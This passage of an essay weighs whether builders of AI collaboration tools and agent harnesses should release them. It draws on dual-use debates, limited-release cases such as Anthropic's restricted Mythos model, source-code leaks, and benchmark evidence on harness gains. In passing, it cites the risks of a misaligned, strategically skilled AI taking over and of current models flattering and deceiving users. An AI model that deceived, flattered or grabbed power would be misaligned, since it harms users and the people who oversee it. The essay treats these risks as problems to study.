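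Wei Dai proposed something similar in *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* (2026). An AI system good enough at strategy might realise that recursive self-improvement was too dangerous to attempt yet. It could then help people arrange a pause, for instance by advising governments or arguing persuasively for one. Dai thought strategic skill might be easier to develop than philosophical skill, because the goal is clearer. The plan depends on those systems being on humanity's side, and Dai warned that if they weren't, better strategic skill would make it easier for them to take over.

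A critic on LessWrong objected to all proposals of this kind. AI systems are bad at alignment research partly because they form unreliable beliefs, reason poorly about vague concepts and struggle with questions that have no answer key. The critic pointed out that the same weaknesses hold back AI research in general, so an improvement in one is likely to improve the other. Gains also tend to spread between tasks. Training models on logic puzzles has improved their scores on unrelated mathematics tests, and the critic also cited chain-of-thought prompting as an example.

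The critic also doubted that skill was the main obstacle to handing safety research over to AI systems. People first need to be able to trust a system, and current models still flatter and sometimes deceive their users. Reasoning will probably improve anyway as models get larger, but trustworthiness may not improve without deliberate effort. On this view, researchers who want a handover to go well should work directly on making models trustworthy.

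These arguments concern better models, and a collaboration tool changes only the interface, which avoids some of the danger. Another LessWrong commenter suggested that tools for making groups of people better at strategy would involve less of a trade-off than making AI better at strategy. But the objection about shared needs still applies, because capabilities researchers also have to weigh vague ideas and decide what to try next. If the tool helps its users discover a better way of prompting, developers can train that into the next model, as they did with chain-of-thought.

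Abram Demski saw the same overlap as good news. *Anti-Slop Interventions?* takes seriously the idea that AI is most likely to cause disaster through slop, meaning plausible-looking work that is wrong, rather than through scheming. If so, AI companies and alignment researchers both want models that make fewer subtle mistakes. Demski contrasted this with an older view among safety researchers, that most research is dual-use and should therefore be kept secret or disclosed carefully. Which view is right depends on whether companies would use the improvement to check their safety work or to train the next model sooner, and they could easily do both.

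The critic's most useful point for a tool builder concerns three claims that people sometimes make together:

- outsiders can make real progress on the abilities that safety research needs, because AI companies have neglected them;
- those abilities overlap with the ones that capabilities research needs;
- the project is harmless, because companies have spent so much on AI that no easy gains in capabilities remain.

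If the first two claims are true, the third can't be, because an easy gain in an overlapping ability is also an easy gain in capabilities. The 2024 draft avoids the contradiction by denying most of the overlap, on the grounds that such interfaces help with reading and writing while capabilities research is mostly coding. The concession to Leake about experiments weakens that defence. A builder can also accept the overlap and argue that the benefit outweighs the harm, which is consistent but requires someone to weigh the two.

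Builders' own judgment about whether to release their tools deserves some distrust. A commenter under *A note about differential technological development* observed that most of the ways such work could help alignment haven't happened yet, so one can argue for almost any conclusion. People naturally prefer the conclusion that their own project is good. The same uncertainty could let someone who doesn't want to spend months documenting code conclude that keeping it private is the responsible choice, but builders usually like their own tools, so they are more likely to favor release.

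The critic was not certain that speeding up these abilities does more harm than good, but called it a bad bet when other work looks equally promising and less risky. The critic would reconsider if someone showed that an ability could be improved narrowly, without a general method that others could reuse.

### Work that needs calendar time

Some safety work can't go much faster however good the tools are. The critic's examples were campaigning for a pause, raising money for a new alignment technique and developing ways to verify how others use their computing power. A campaigner with a better writing tool can draft a briefing in an hour instead of a day, but still has to wait for a committee to meet. Some research also has to be done in sequence. If a release brings dangerous AI forward by a month, all these projects lose that month, including those the tool doesn't help.

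Another of the critic's points counts against the 2024 draft's hope of more effective persuasion. AI companies will have the most computing power and possibly better models than they release. If AI becomes good at lobbying, they will be able to use it to argue against a pause more effectively than campaigners can argue for one.

Employees of leading AI companies also warned in *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a public statement, that automated AI research could outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. An early version of the page listed 1,171 signatories, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief executive of Anthropic. By 4 August there were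 more than 1,300, according to *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (Gottheimer, 2026).

The statement is more modest than its reception might suggest. The signatories asked for a way to slow everyone down together, which would put a company at much less of a disadvantage than slowing down alone. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted that the statement doesn't call for a stop or a pause. It also wasn't a revolt against management. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, quoted supportive responses from both OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the wording.

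Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that extra time is more valuable now than it was in 2023. He wrote that early proposals for a pause made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. The models of 2023 were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so studying them for dangerous behaviour was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can do both, so researchers can learn from them directly. Amodei believed that an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

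This is another reason to think that Christiano's trade of time now for time later has become less attractive since 2023, because a builder who makes it today gives up time when researchers can study capable models. The trade could still be worthwhile if the most valuable time is still to come, and Amodei did expect the critical capabilities to come later.

Not every collaboration tool seriously threatens the time that remains. The signatories were worried about AI systems that do AI research, and a harness that makes research agents more productive is much closer to that concern than a program for arranging blocks of text. They also described companies and countries as trapped by competition, since anyone who slows down alone falls behind. A hobbyist with an unpublished tool has no market share to protect and loses little by waiting. But if the tool would have sped up AI research by only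 a few hours, waiting gains no more than that.

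## Sharing with a limited group, and whether a tool can be contained

A builder who sees merit in the arguments both for and against release can finish the tool and control who gets it. The aim is to give safety researchers a dual-use tool before capabilities researchers have it. The benefit depends on how long this head start lasts, because outsiders may obtain a copy or build something similar.

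### Barriers and chosen users

*Cyborgism* proposed starting with soft barriers, which discourage outsiders without shutting them out. Its two examples were avoiding public demonstrations of new tools and avoiding "plug and play" systems that are immediately useful. A capabilities researcher who has never seen the tool won't look for it, and one who has heard of it may give up if it takes a week to install.

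Dupuis and janus admitted that these barriers would probably work less well the more a tool sped up research. Suppose a tool takes 40 hours to set up. If it saves an hour a week, recovering that time takes 40 weeks, and most people won't bother. If it saves 20 hours a week, recovering the time takes two weeks, and an AI company would readily assign an engineer to it. So the barrier deters people only from tools that hardly matter. It's also a bigger obstacle for a lone alignment researcher than for a company with engineers to spare. Avoiding demonstrations has a similar weakness, because people talk about a tool that changes how they work.

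Someone else can also remove a soft barrier. Loom's awkward installation acted as one, whether or not janus meant it to, and celeste's easier version removed it in May 2023, only months after *Cyborgism* appeared. If soft barriers seem too weak, *Cyborgism* proposes keeping significant parts of the source code private and carefully restricting who can use new tools.

Abram Demski proposed choosing a tool's users before building it. In *LLMs for Alignment Research* (2024), Demski reported that language models helped with programming, where one can keep pointing out errors until the code works, but produced "garbage" on technical AI safety. The models agreed with whatever Demski said and mostly summarised it back. This was a personal impression, without systematic experiments to support it, and it covered only mathematical and philosophical safety work. Demski's remedy was to pair safety researchers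 with engineers who specialise in generative AI. The engineers would build tools, and the researchers would use them in their own work and report what was wrong. A pair could be two people or two organisations.

Demski added the condition that the researchers should have some approach to alignment other than using AI to speed up alignment research. Otherwise, the project is circular, because the tool has no independent work to speed up.

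One tool Demski had in mind would let a researcher highlight a faulty passage in a model's answer and pick or write a correction. The tool would then suggest changes to the written principles that guide the model and show how each change would affect other answers. The researcher could revise the changes until they fixed the problem without causing new ones.

Demski wanted publicly available models to favour safety research too, so the proposal doesn't depend on secrecy. But pairing an engineer with a researcher limits who has the tool at first and shapes what the engineer builds. An engineer who spends months watching a researcher struggle with definitions will probably make something that helps with definitions. Pairing also guards against a danger *Cyborgism* described, that builders lose touch with their users and produce useless software.

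A commenter on Demski's post mentioned a tool that is narrow in this way, a chatbot that searches a collection of alignment articles before it answers. A capabilities team would gain little from copying it. But another commenter pointed out that many people working on safety spend much of their time on ordinary machine learning and mathematics. A tool that speeds up that work would be just as useful to a capabilities team, so its builder would have to rely on controlling who gets a copy.

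### Who gains from a disclosure

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a way to judge whether publishing research prevents more misuse than it enables. Shevlane and Dafoe wrote it after OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, an early text-generating model, in February 2019. Critics of that decision borrowed arguments from computer security, where researchers usually publish the flaws they find after warning the software's maker. Shevlane and Dafoe thought the comparison was misleading. A software company can often write a fix within weeks and send it to every user automatically. But when a researcher showed in 2003 how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, the only complete fix was to replace the master-key system in each building.

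Their framework deals mainly with deliberate misuse, but an appendix extends it to people who use a technology negligently or care more about other goals than about the risk. This extension fits collaboration tools better, because capabilities researchers aren't trying to cause a catastrophe.

Sharing a tool matters less if these people would get the knowledge anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe expect publication to matter most to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not skilled enough to discover it. Who falls in this zone depends on which part of a release is considered. A leading AI company could probably write a program like Loom in days, so the source code would help it very little. It is more likely to lack the idea, or evidence that the idea is worth pursuing, and a good demonstration supplies both. A student or a small alignment group is more likely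 to lack the code.

Demonstrating a tool while withholding its code therefore looks worse than it did in Christiano's argument. It still informs the public, but it gives AI companies most of what they could use and leaves out many of the researchers the builder hoped to help. *Cyborgism* advises against demonstrations, which avoids this problem but gives up the public understanding that Christiano valued most.

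According to Shevlane and Dafoe, whether people can use a piece of knowledge depends on whether they notice and understand it, and on how much else they need. Most collaboration tools need only a model that anyone can pay to use. Skill may be a better barrier than money. *Cyborgism* describes a plan to train alignment researchers to use its tools, because steering a base model well takes an intuition for how it behaves. Someone who copied Loom would get its tree of continuations but would still need months of practice to use it well.

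Another factor in the framework is whether defenders can act on what they learn. A blueprint for a uranium centrifuge, for example, doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. A collaboration tool does better by this standard, because safety researchers can use it in their own work. But the defences against faster AI development are things like new alignment methods that companies agree to adopt, and those are slower to develop and spread than a software patch.

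Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing would make misuse worse, on balance, in a significant fraction of AI cases. They left out benefits unrelated to security, such as scientific progress, and said their framework should be only one input to a decision.

### What people would have built anyway

In a 2023 comment on Christiano's argument, the alignment researcher John Wentworth said the most important consideration was what people would have done anyway. His example was ChaosGPT, an AI agent that someone gave the goal of destroying humanity as a stunt. If people are about to build such an agent, he thought, testing a version of it in a controlled setting shortly beforehand is a clear improvement. Building a better version than anyone would have tried, or building it much sooner, is probably a bad idea. Wentworth admitted that nobody knows in advance what others will try,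 so some cases are unclear.

Shevlane and Dafoe accept only part of this test. They consider the chance that a dangerous user will discover something independently, but they tell researchers to disregard the chance that another researcher will publish it. In their view, researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

Suppose five builders have similar unpublished tools, and each expects one of the others to publish within a year. If each concludes that holding back is pointless, their expectations will cause all five to publish. Wentworth saw the same problem and didn't want such expectations to lead every major AI lab to build something dangerous. He thought ChaosGPT was different because somebody would have built it whatever anyone expected the labs to do.

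So a builder can reasonably discount a release that others would make regardless, but not one they would make only because they expect the builder to release too. In 2023, the few people writing unusual interfaces for language models were in somewhat the same position as the five builders. People building agent harnesses no longer are. If one hobbyist held back a harness in late 2026, it would have almost no influence on what large companies do, or on people who can already download a leading agent's harness.

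### How long ideas and code stay private

The history of chain-of-thought prompting suggests that holding back an idea achieves little if other people are using the same models. Janus and other heavy users of GPT-3 knew of the technique well before it was widely recognised, and it stayed obscure mostly because few people were paying attention. A builder can't count on similar obscurity now that more than a billion people use AI.

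Agent harnesses followed a similar course. Christiano had described in 2015 and 2016 how a model might solve harder problems by reasoning in steps and splitting up tasks. By mid-2023, ARC Evals had built agents for its tests and was withholding the details. Meanwhile, anyone could download Auto-GPT, a program that has a model set and carry out its own subtasks, and researchers had published Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft. Withholding the general idea of a harness would have achieved nothing by then.

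One participant in the discussion of Christiano's post said that Auto-GPT didn't actually work, which suggests that a public idea can still leave most of the engineering undone, and that the details may have been worth more than the idea. Another, who was developing language-model tools for alignment research, said that some people had seen such agents coming, but that many others concerned about alignment seemed to have been blindsided. This participant worried that secrecy could leave safety researchers uninformed while capabilities researchers talked freely, but still favoured keeping most of the existing restrictions at the time.

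A tool's engineering can leak even when its developer tries to keep it private, as happened with Claude Code in 2026. Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, let anyone install this coding agent but kept its readable source code private. At the end of March, the company accidentally included a debugging file in a routine update, and a security researcher noticed that the file revealed the source. Shrivastava's *Anthropic leaks source code for Claude Code again* describes this as the second such leak in a year. The code also revealed unreleased features, including a mode in which the agent keeps working in the background while the user is away.

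Developers copied the code across GitHub, and Anthropic sent takedown notices. GitHub disabled more than 8,100 repositories within hours, according to *Claude Code Source Leak*, a timeline by Kilo, which makes its own coding agent. By then a South Korean developer, Sigrid Jin, had started using OpenAI's Codex to rewrite the program in another programming language, Python, which made it harder to remove. Jin published the rewrite before sunrise, and about 50,000 people marked it as a favourite in roughly two hours. Futurism's *Claude Leak Shows That Anthropic Is Tracking Users' Vulgar Language* later reported nearly 100,000 copies of the project on GitHub. Shrivastava noted that the legal status of such a rewrite is unclear.

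Those numbers measure interest, and nobody has shown that the rewrite worked as well as the original. But the rewrite does show how quickly someone can rebuild the structure of a professional harness once its source is visible. A coding agent did much of the work, so coding agents are making other tools easier to copy. IBTimes UK's *'More Open Than OpenAI'* said the attempts to remove the code were futile.

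A tool that only a few trusted people have is less exposed than Claude Code, which was a mass product, but the risk increases with each user. Suppose each person has a 1% chance per month (an invented figure) of letting the tool out, through carelessness or by passing it to a friend. With three users, the tool has a 0.99³⁶, or about 70%, chance of staying private for a year. With ten users the chance is about 30%, and with fifty it is below 1%. One of Demski's pairs might keep a tool private for some time. At the same monthly rate, a tool shared with all of the roughly 300 alignment researchers that Steiner counted in 2023 would almost certainly get out within months.

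### Restricting a model

The largest recent experiment in limited release involved a model, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. The model was unusually good at finding security flaws in software and writing programs that exploit them, and Anthropic said it had no plans to make it generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), access went to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model.

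Anthropic still published the model's test results, a long safety report, and technical details of some flaws that software makers had already fixed, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. For many unfixed flaws, it published only a cryptographic hash, a short code that is computed from a document but doesn't reveal its contents. When the company later releases the document, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text hasn't changed. A tool builder could use the same method to establish who had an idea first without disclosing it.

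By June, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, and it expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. The limited release covered an interface as well as a model, since Anthropic was also offering trusted security teams, on request, the tools it had developed to help its partners find flaws faster.

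A model of the same class became generally available on 9 June, nine weeks after the restriction began. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the new model, Claude Fable 5, had safeguards that blocked requests in high-risk areas such as cybersecurity and biology and sent most of them to a weaker model. Anthropic said it had released Fable 5 because it was more confident in those safeguards. A week earlier, it had written that it had not yet developed the safeguards needed for general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either.

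The model's hacking skills stayed restricted. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the company released the same model, without some of the safeguards, as a new version of Mythos, which Nolan says went to vetted partners. In October, Anthropic replaced the original arrangement with three levels of access that security professionals can apply for. So the model's general abilities stayed private for nine weeks, while control over its hacking skills has lasted much longer.

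The restriction had at least some outside support. *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary* (Willison, 2026) is a software developer's first reaction, written on the day of the announcement. The 10,000 flaws the partners found don't by themselves show how much the new model added, because the partners might have found many of them with an older model if they had searched as hard.

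A head start of a few months can be valuable in security because a flaw stays fixed once users have installed the repair. Anthropic said that checking, reporting and repairing flaws had become slower than finding them, which meant that much of the benefit depended on people catching up. Alignment researchers have no similar list of flaws to fix. A few months alone with a better tool would let them do some extra research, but the tool would still be dangerous when others got it.

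Anthropic could restrict Mythos because customers never received the model. They sent requests to servers run by Anthropic or a large cloud company and got back answers. The provider could therefore decide who had access, filter requests and switch the service off. A builder could not withdraw a downloaded program in this way. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that complying meant disabling both models for every customer. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that the government lifted its controls on 30 June and that Fable 5 was due back the next day.

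Knowing that a model exists also doesn't enable anyone to run it. Fortune had reported in March, after a data leak, that Mythos existed, but reproducing it would take an enormous amount of computing power and training methods that Anthropic hadn't published. GPT-2 was much easier to reproduce because it was smaller and OpenAI had published the research behind it. Shevlane and Dafoe report that two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version in 2019 to show that partial secrecy was futile. To reproduce an interface, a competent programmer may need little more than a description. For example, "Show several continuations as a tree and let the user pick" is enough to start building Loom.

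A builder can get some of Anthropic's control by running a tool on a server and giving users only a login. The code that assembles prompts and handles replies would stay private, and the builder could cut off anyone who misused the tool. But users would have to send their unpublished research through the builder's server, which some safety researchers would refuse to do. Users would still see how the tool behaves, and any of them could describe it to a coding agent and ask for a copy.

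## How much a better interface adds, and whether models absorb it

The arguments for release and for restraint both assume that a good interface draws out a lot of ability a model already has. If it draws out only a little, publishing a tool won't do much to teach the public or speed up AI research, and it hardly matters how long the tool stays private.

In 2023 the assumption had good support. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) reviewed improvements made after a model's main training, such as better prompts, access to a web browser, and scaffolding. It compared them by estimating how much more computing power a developer would have had to use in training to get the same gain. Most of the improvements were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. The estimates were based on published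 results, and each applied only to certain tasks.

The gap seems to have peaked soon afterwards. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tracked it in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute compared the strongest model in a simple harness with the strongest agent anyone had built, using SWE-bench, a benchmark that gives an agent a real bug report from an open-source project and runs tests on its fix. The difference was largest in late 2024, when the better harness raised the average success rate by almost 40%. By late 2025 the scores were converging. The institute couldn't tell whether harnesses mattered less, the benchmark was running out of hard tasks, or builders hadn't yet caught up with the newest models.

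### One model in several harnesses

Comparing different harnesses on the same model helps to settle this. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, collected published scores from such comparisons. With GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scores ranged from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the harness. With Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, they ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%, and some of that gap may come from differences between the two models. mini-SWE-agent, a harness of about 100 lines of code, scored within a point of a far more elaborate one.

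METR (formerly ARC Evals) measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task can be, in hours of a skilled person's work, before the model fails more than half the time. Critics thought METR's plain harnesses made models look weaker than they are, so METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared them with the products that Anthropic and OpenAI had tuned for their own models. One of METR's harnesses is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. The other has copies of the model propose several actions and rate them before one is carried out.

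METR resampled its results many times and counted how often the commercial product beat the bare loop. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code did so in 50.7% of the samples. With GPT-5, Codex did so in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argued that much of the improvement software engineers noticed during 2025 came from Claude Code and Codex, and that METR's chart missed it by leaving those products out. Someone from METR replied in the comments that METR had tested both. The engineers may still have been right about their own work. As METR pointed out, people mostly use these products interactively and check in as the agent works, while its tests involved no person. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a test run by offering further help, even though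 there was no user to respond.

Results also vary between identical runs, because models choose their words partly at random. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) compared this variation with the effects of switching harness or model. They ran seven models in three harnesses, Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, and repeated many of the runs. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a version of the benchmark screened by human reviewers, repeating a run changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median. Switching harness also changed 13%, while switching model changed 26%.

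No harness led consistently. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36, 37 and 36 of the 45 tasks in three runs with Claude Code, 37 with mini-SWE-agent and 38 with OpenCode. Liu and Han also ran Claude Opus 5 in a year-old release of Claude Code, and its score was within one task of its score in the current release. On these tasks, a year of a leading company's work on its harness made no detectable difference to what the model could solve.

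*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result on 642 longer coding tasks. The choice of task explained 32% of the variation in whether an agent succeeded, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. The table gives the lowest and highest pass rates for individual models across three harnesses.

| Model | Tasks | Lowest | Highest | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | SWE-bench Verified without its hardest tasks | 70.1% | 79.3% | Liu and Han |
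| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | the same, average of two runs | 81.8% | 83.6% | Liu and Han |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 391 of the same tasks | 93.1% | 95.1% | Liu and Han |
| Inkling | SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 84.1% | 91.6% | Dan and colleagues |
| Kimi K3 | SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 96.0% | 97.7% | Dan and colleagues |
| GLM-5.3 | SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 95.6% | 96.6% | Dan and colleagues |

The small gaps in the table partly reflect easy tasks, since a harness can add little when a model already passes 95% of a test. That can't be the whole explanation, because Opus 5.5 failed about a fifth of the 45 hardest tasks and the harness still made no clear difference. An elaborate harness can even make results worse. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested four models on long chains of coding requests, each in three fuller harnesses and in the minimal mini-SWE-agent. The fuller harnesses did not reliably beat the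 minimal one in any of the twelve comparisons, and they did reliably worse in five.

The larger gaps tend to have specific causes. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode, apparently because that harness doesn't prompt a model to continue when an answer hits the length limit. Of the 34 attempts cut off this way, 33 failed. Yet on the hardest tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent. A builder therefore can't assume that a new harness that greatly improves one model will help the next one.

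The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *Why benchmarking is hard* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. It found that switching harness changed scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, and that weaker models were more sensitive. Epoch AI also reported in *SWE-bench Verified* that scores rose significantly when it updated its version of the benchmark, an update that included a greatly upgraded harness. Some gaps of this size may come from noise or faulty setup. Liu and Han cite a case in which ten runs of one unchanged system differed by up to 6 points, and another in which a harness scored 19.1% when poorly connected to the benchmark and 73.4% when properly connected.

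A harness does change the cost. With one model, GLM-5.3-Flash, a solved task cost about three times as much in Claude Code as in OpenCode. A cheaper harness would let a company run more research agents on the same budget, so releasing one could speed up AI development without making any agent more capable. The harness may also affect how agents fail. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, tested two models in three harnesses and found that each harness had its own typical failure with both models, such as idling until time ran out.

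All these comparisons start from a working harness. Even mini-SWE-agent lets a model run commands and see the results, which a plain chat window doesn't. Moving from chatting to acting may therefore add a great deal, while further refinements add little. Anyone can already download software that lets a model act. The 2024 draft's discourse-lag formula requires a large gap between the best interface and the common one, and for coding agents built on the strongest models, that gap has mostly closed.

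### Harnesses tuned to one kind of task

General-purpose harnesses may have converged because their makers copied the same good ideas. A harness built for one kind of task can still do much better. *Meta-Harness* (2026) describes a coding agent that rewrites a harness, tests the new version, studies what went wrong and tries again. One harness it found raised accuracy on 200 olympiad-level mathematics problems by an average of 4.7 points across five models not used in the search. *AutoSaddler* (2026) reports gains of 9 and 10 points on two agent benchmarks from a similar method. A harness tuned with Claude Opus 4.6 still improved the much smaller Haiku 4.5 by 5.6 points.

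These gains could mean that the model solves problems it couldn't solve before, or that it more often solves problems it already solved sometimes. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, distinguished these possibilities by letting each system attempt every task many times. They measured a system's reliability by the share of tasks it solves on a single try, and its reach by the share it solves at least once in, say, 64 tries.

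On a benchmark that asks for the criminal charges in a legal case, a tuned harness let a small model beat one six times its size by 16 points on a single try. With 64 tries each, the small model solved 56% of the cases and the large one 60%, so the harness had mostly made the small model more consistent. On a benchmark of questions that require several searches, some tuned harnesses let a small model outscore one four times its size overall, but never on the questions labelled hard.

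Still, a harness sometimes made a problem solvable. One question was about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The original harness repeated the question as its second search, so in 128 tries it never found the page on the producer. The tuned harness searched for the name it had just found, reached the page 125 times and got the answer right 122 times. Harnesses made more problems solvable mainly in tasks where the model could look up new information.

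In a program like Loom, the best outputs a model can produce matter more than its reliability, because the user sees many continuations and keeps the best. If each continuation has a 5% chance of containing a good idea, fifty of them have a 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, chance of containing at least one. A harness that made the model more consistent but narrowed its range of outputs could leave this user worse off. However, the user benefits from seeing many continuations only if they can recognise the good idea.

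Some of the gains from tuned harnesses may also come from repeated attempts. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) cites a finding that evolving a harness doesn't reliably beat letting the original system try several times, or revise its answer, on the same budget. Current frontier models can also diagnose and improve a harness themselves, though unevenly, according to *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026). A company that wants a better harness for AI research may soon only need to ask a model for one, whether or not a hobbyist publishes theirs.

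### Whether a person adds anything

Almost none of this evidence involves a person, though cyborgism depends on one. In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, most of them with older kinds of AI. People working with AI did better than people alone, but on average worse than the better of the two working alone. Compared with that better partner, teams did worse at making decisions, such as judging whether something is fake, and better at creating content. They tended to outperform both partners when the person was the stronger one, and to do worse than the AI when the AI was stronger. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that the studies from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, showed no overall effect in either direction.

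A person can make a more accurate AI system's results worse. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example in which the AI was right 73% of the time, the person 55% and the team 69%. Out of 100 cases, the person had 27 AI mistakes to correct and 73 right answers to leave alone. Since the team got only 69 right, it must have changed four more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. A person who is less accurate than the AI can improve its results only by knowing when to step in.

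Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the 2024 study for generative AI, using AI agents to search for papers, read them and extract the data. By October 2026 it covered 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, that puts the average person with AI ahead of about 70% of people without it. But in the 171 results where the AI was also tested alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35 standard deviations, compared with 0.23 in the 2024 study.

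So generative AI hasn't removed the loss. The 171 results may be unrepresentative, since most researchers never test the AI alone, and Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process. The experiments varied greatly, so the average is weak evidence about any particular tool. Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the job, and a Loom user works more like that than like someone reviewing an AI's verdict.

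Practice may matter as well. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed 74 studies from the original meta-analysis and found that most gave participants little chance to learn. Teamwork was somewhat better in studies where participants were told how their answers had turned out, although the evidence was tentative. Cyborgism's advocates expect users to need long practice with a base model, so short experiments with beginners test their claim only weakly, and nobody has yet run a strong test.

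### Cyborg periods

In 2023 Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar suggested that each field might pass through three stages, which fits the finding about who is stronger. In the human period, people clearly outperform AI. In the cyborg period, the two have different strengths, and a team outperforms either alone. In the AI period, the person adds nothing or gets in the way. Chess and go had already been through all three, and Kulveit and Hadshar placed programming, visual art and trading in the cyborg period then. Some fields might skip the cyborg period or never leave it.

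They thought even short cyborg periods could decide the outcome, because teams would then be more powerful than people had ever been and would understand advanced AI better, but people would still be in charge. Afterwards it might be too late to change course. So people working on safety should prepare by practising in teams with AI beforehand and having good interfaces. A collaboration tool would do most of its good and most of its harm during a field's cyborg period.

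For some of the decisions in the meta-analysis, that period appears to be over, because the AI does better alone. It's less clear whether it is over for programming. Dan and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code solved 99.4% of their tasks unaided, leaving four of 642 for a human partner to help with. But people had done much of the work of making the instructions for those tasks precise. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours judging reported defects and repairing tasks, including 119 whose tests required something the instructions hadn't mentioned. An agent can't reliably meet requirements that nobody has given it, so people still contribute by working out what they want and noticing when a test is wrong.

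AI research still seems to be in its cyborg period, at least for choosing problems. In the experiment by Weston's team described earlier, detailed human direction led to harder and more useful benchmarks.

### From steering to training data

*Cyborgism* warned that people would use records of human steering to automate it, but its own plan invited that danger. In a passage marked as very speculative, it proposed fine-tuning models on data from people working as cyborgs so that the models fitted better with the user's own thinking, possibly with a personal model for each user. A model that predicts which continuation its user would choose is a better partner, but it also gives a developer most of what they need to replace the user.

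Chain-of-thought prompting is the clearest case of a technique that moved from the interface into the model. By Christiano's account, several people discovered it independently within two months of GPT-3's release, and OpenAI staff had discussed it before they trained GPT-3. Developers later trained models to do this step-by-step reasoning. Roughly, the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the reasoning behind the correct ones more likely. OpenAI's o1 was the first widely known product of this approach, and its users no longer needed to prompt for the reasoning.

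Epoch AI lists the templates that testers use for a set of difficult science questions, and one popular template still uses the old method, ending with "Let's think step by step". The template for gpt-oss, an open model that OpenAI trained to reason, omits the phrase. When Epoch AI tried different templates and settings with that model, the scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference that chance could explain.

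Models can absorb whole harnesses too. *Training with Harnesses* (2026) describes using a harness to guide a model through a task, then training a model on the results so that it can work without the harness. Training can also make a model dependent on one harness. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on records from one harness scored as much as 29 points lower with another.

Human choices have become training data too. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025) describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI built in, retrained the model that suggests a programmer's next edit, using records of which suggestions programmers accepted or ignored. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. This closely resembles the danger with records of Loom users' picks. Programmers still decide whether to accept a suggestion, but the model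 now makes some of the judgments about which suggestions are worth seeing.

A builder can avoid contributing directly by not recording what users do. But if the tool sends its requests to a commercial model, the model's provider may still see which branch the user continued, and the provider's terms determine what happens to that data. Running a model on the user's own computer prevents this. Neither precaution stops someone else from building a similar tool that keeps records.

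### What Christiano and Habryka expected

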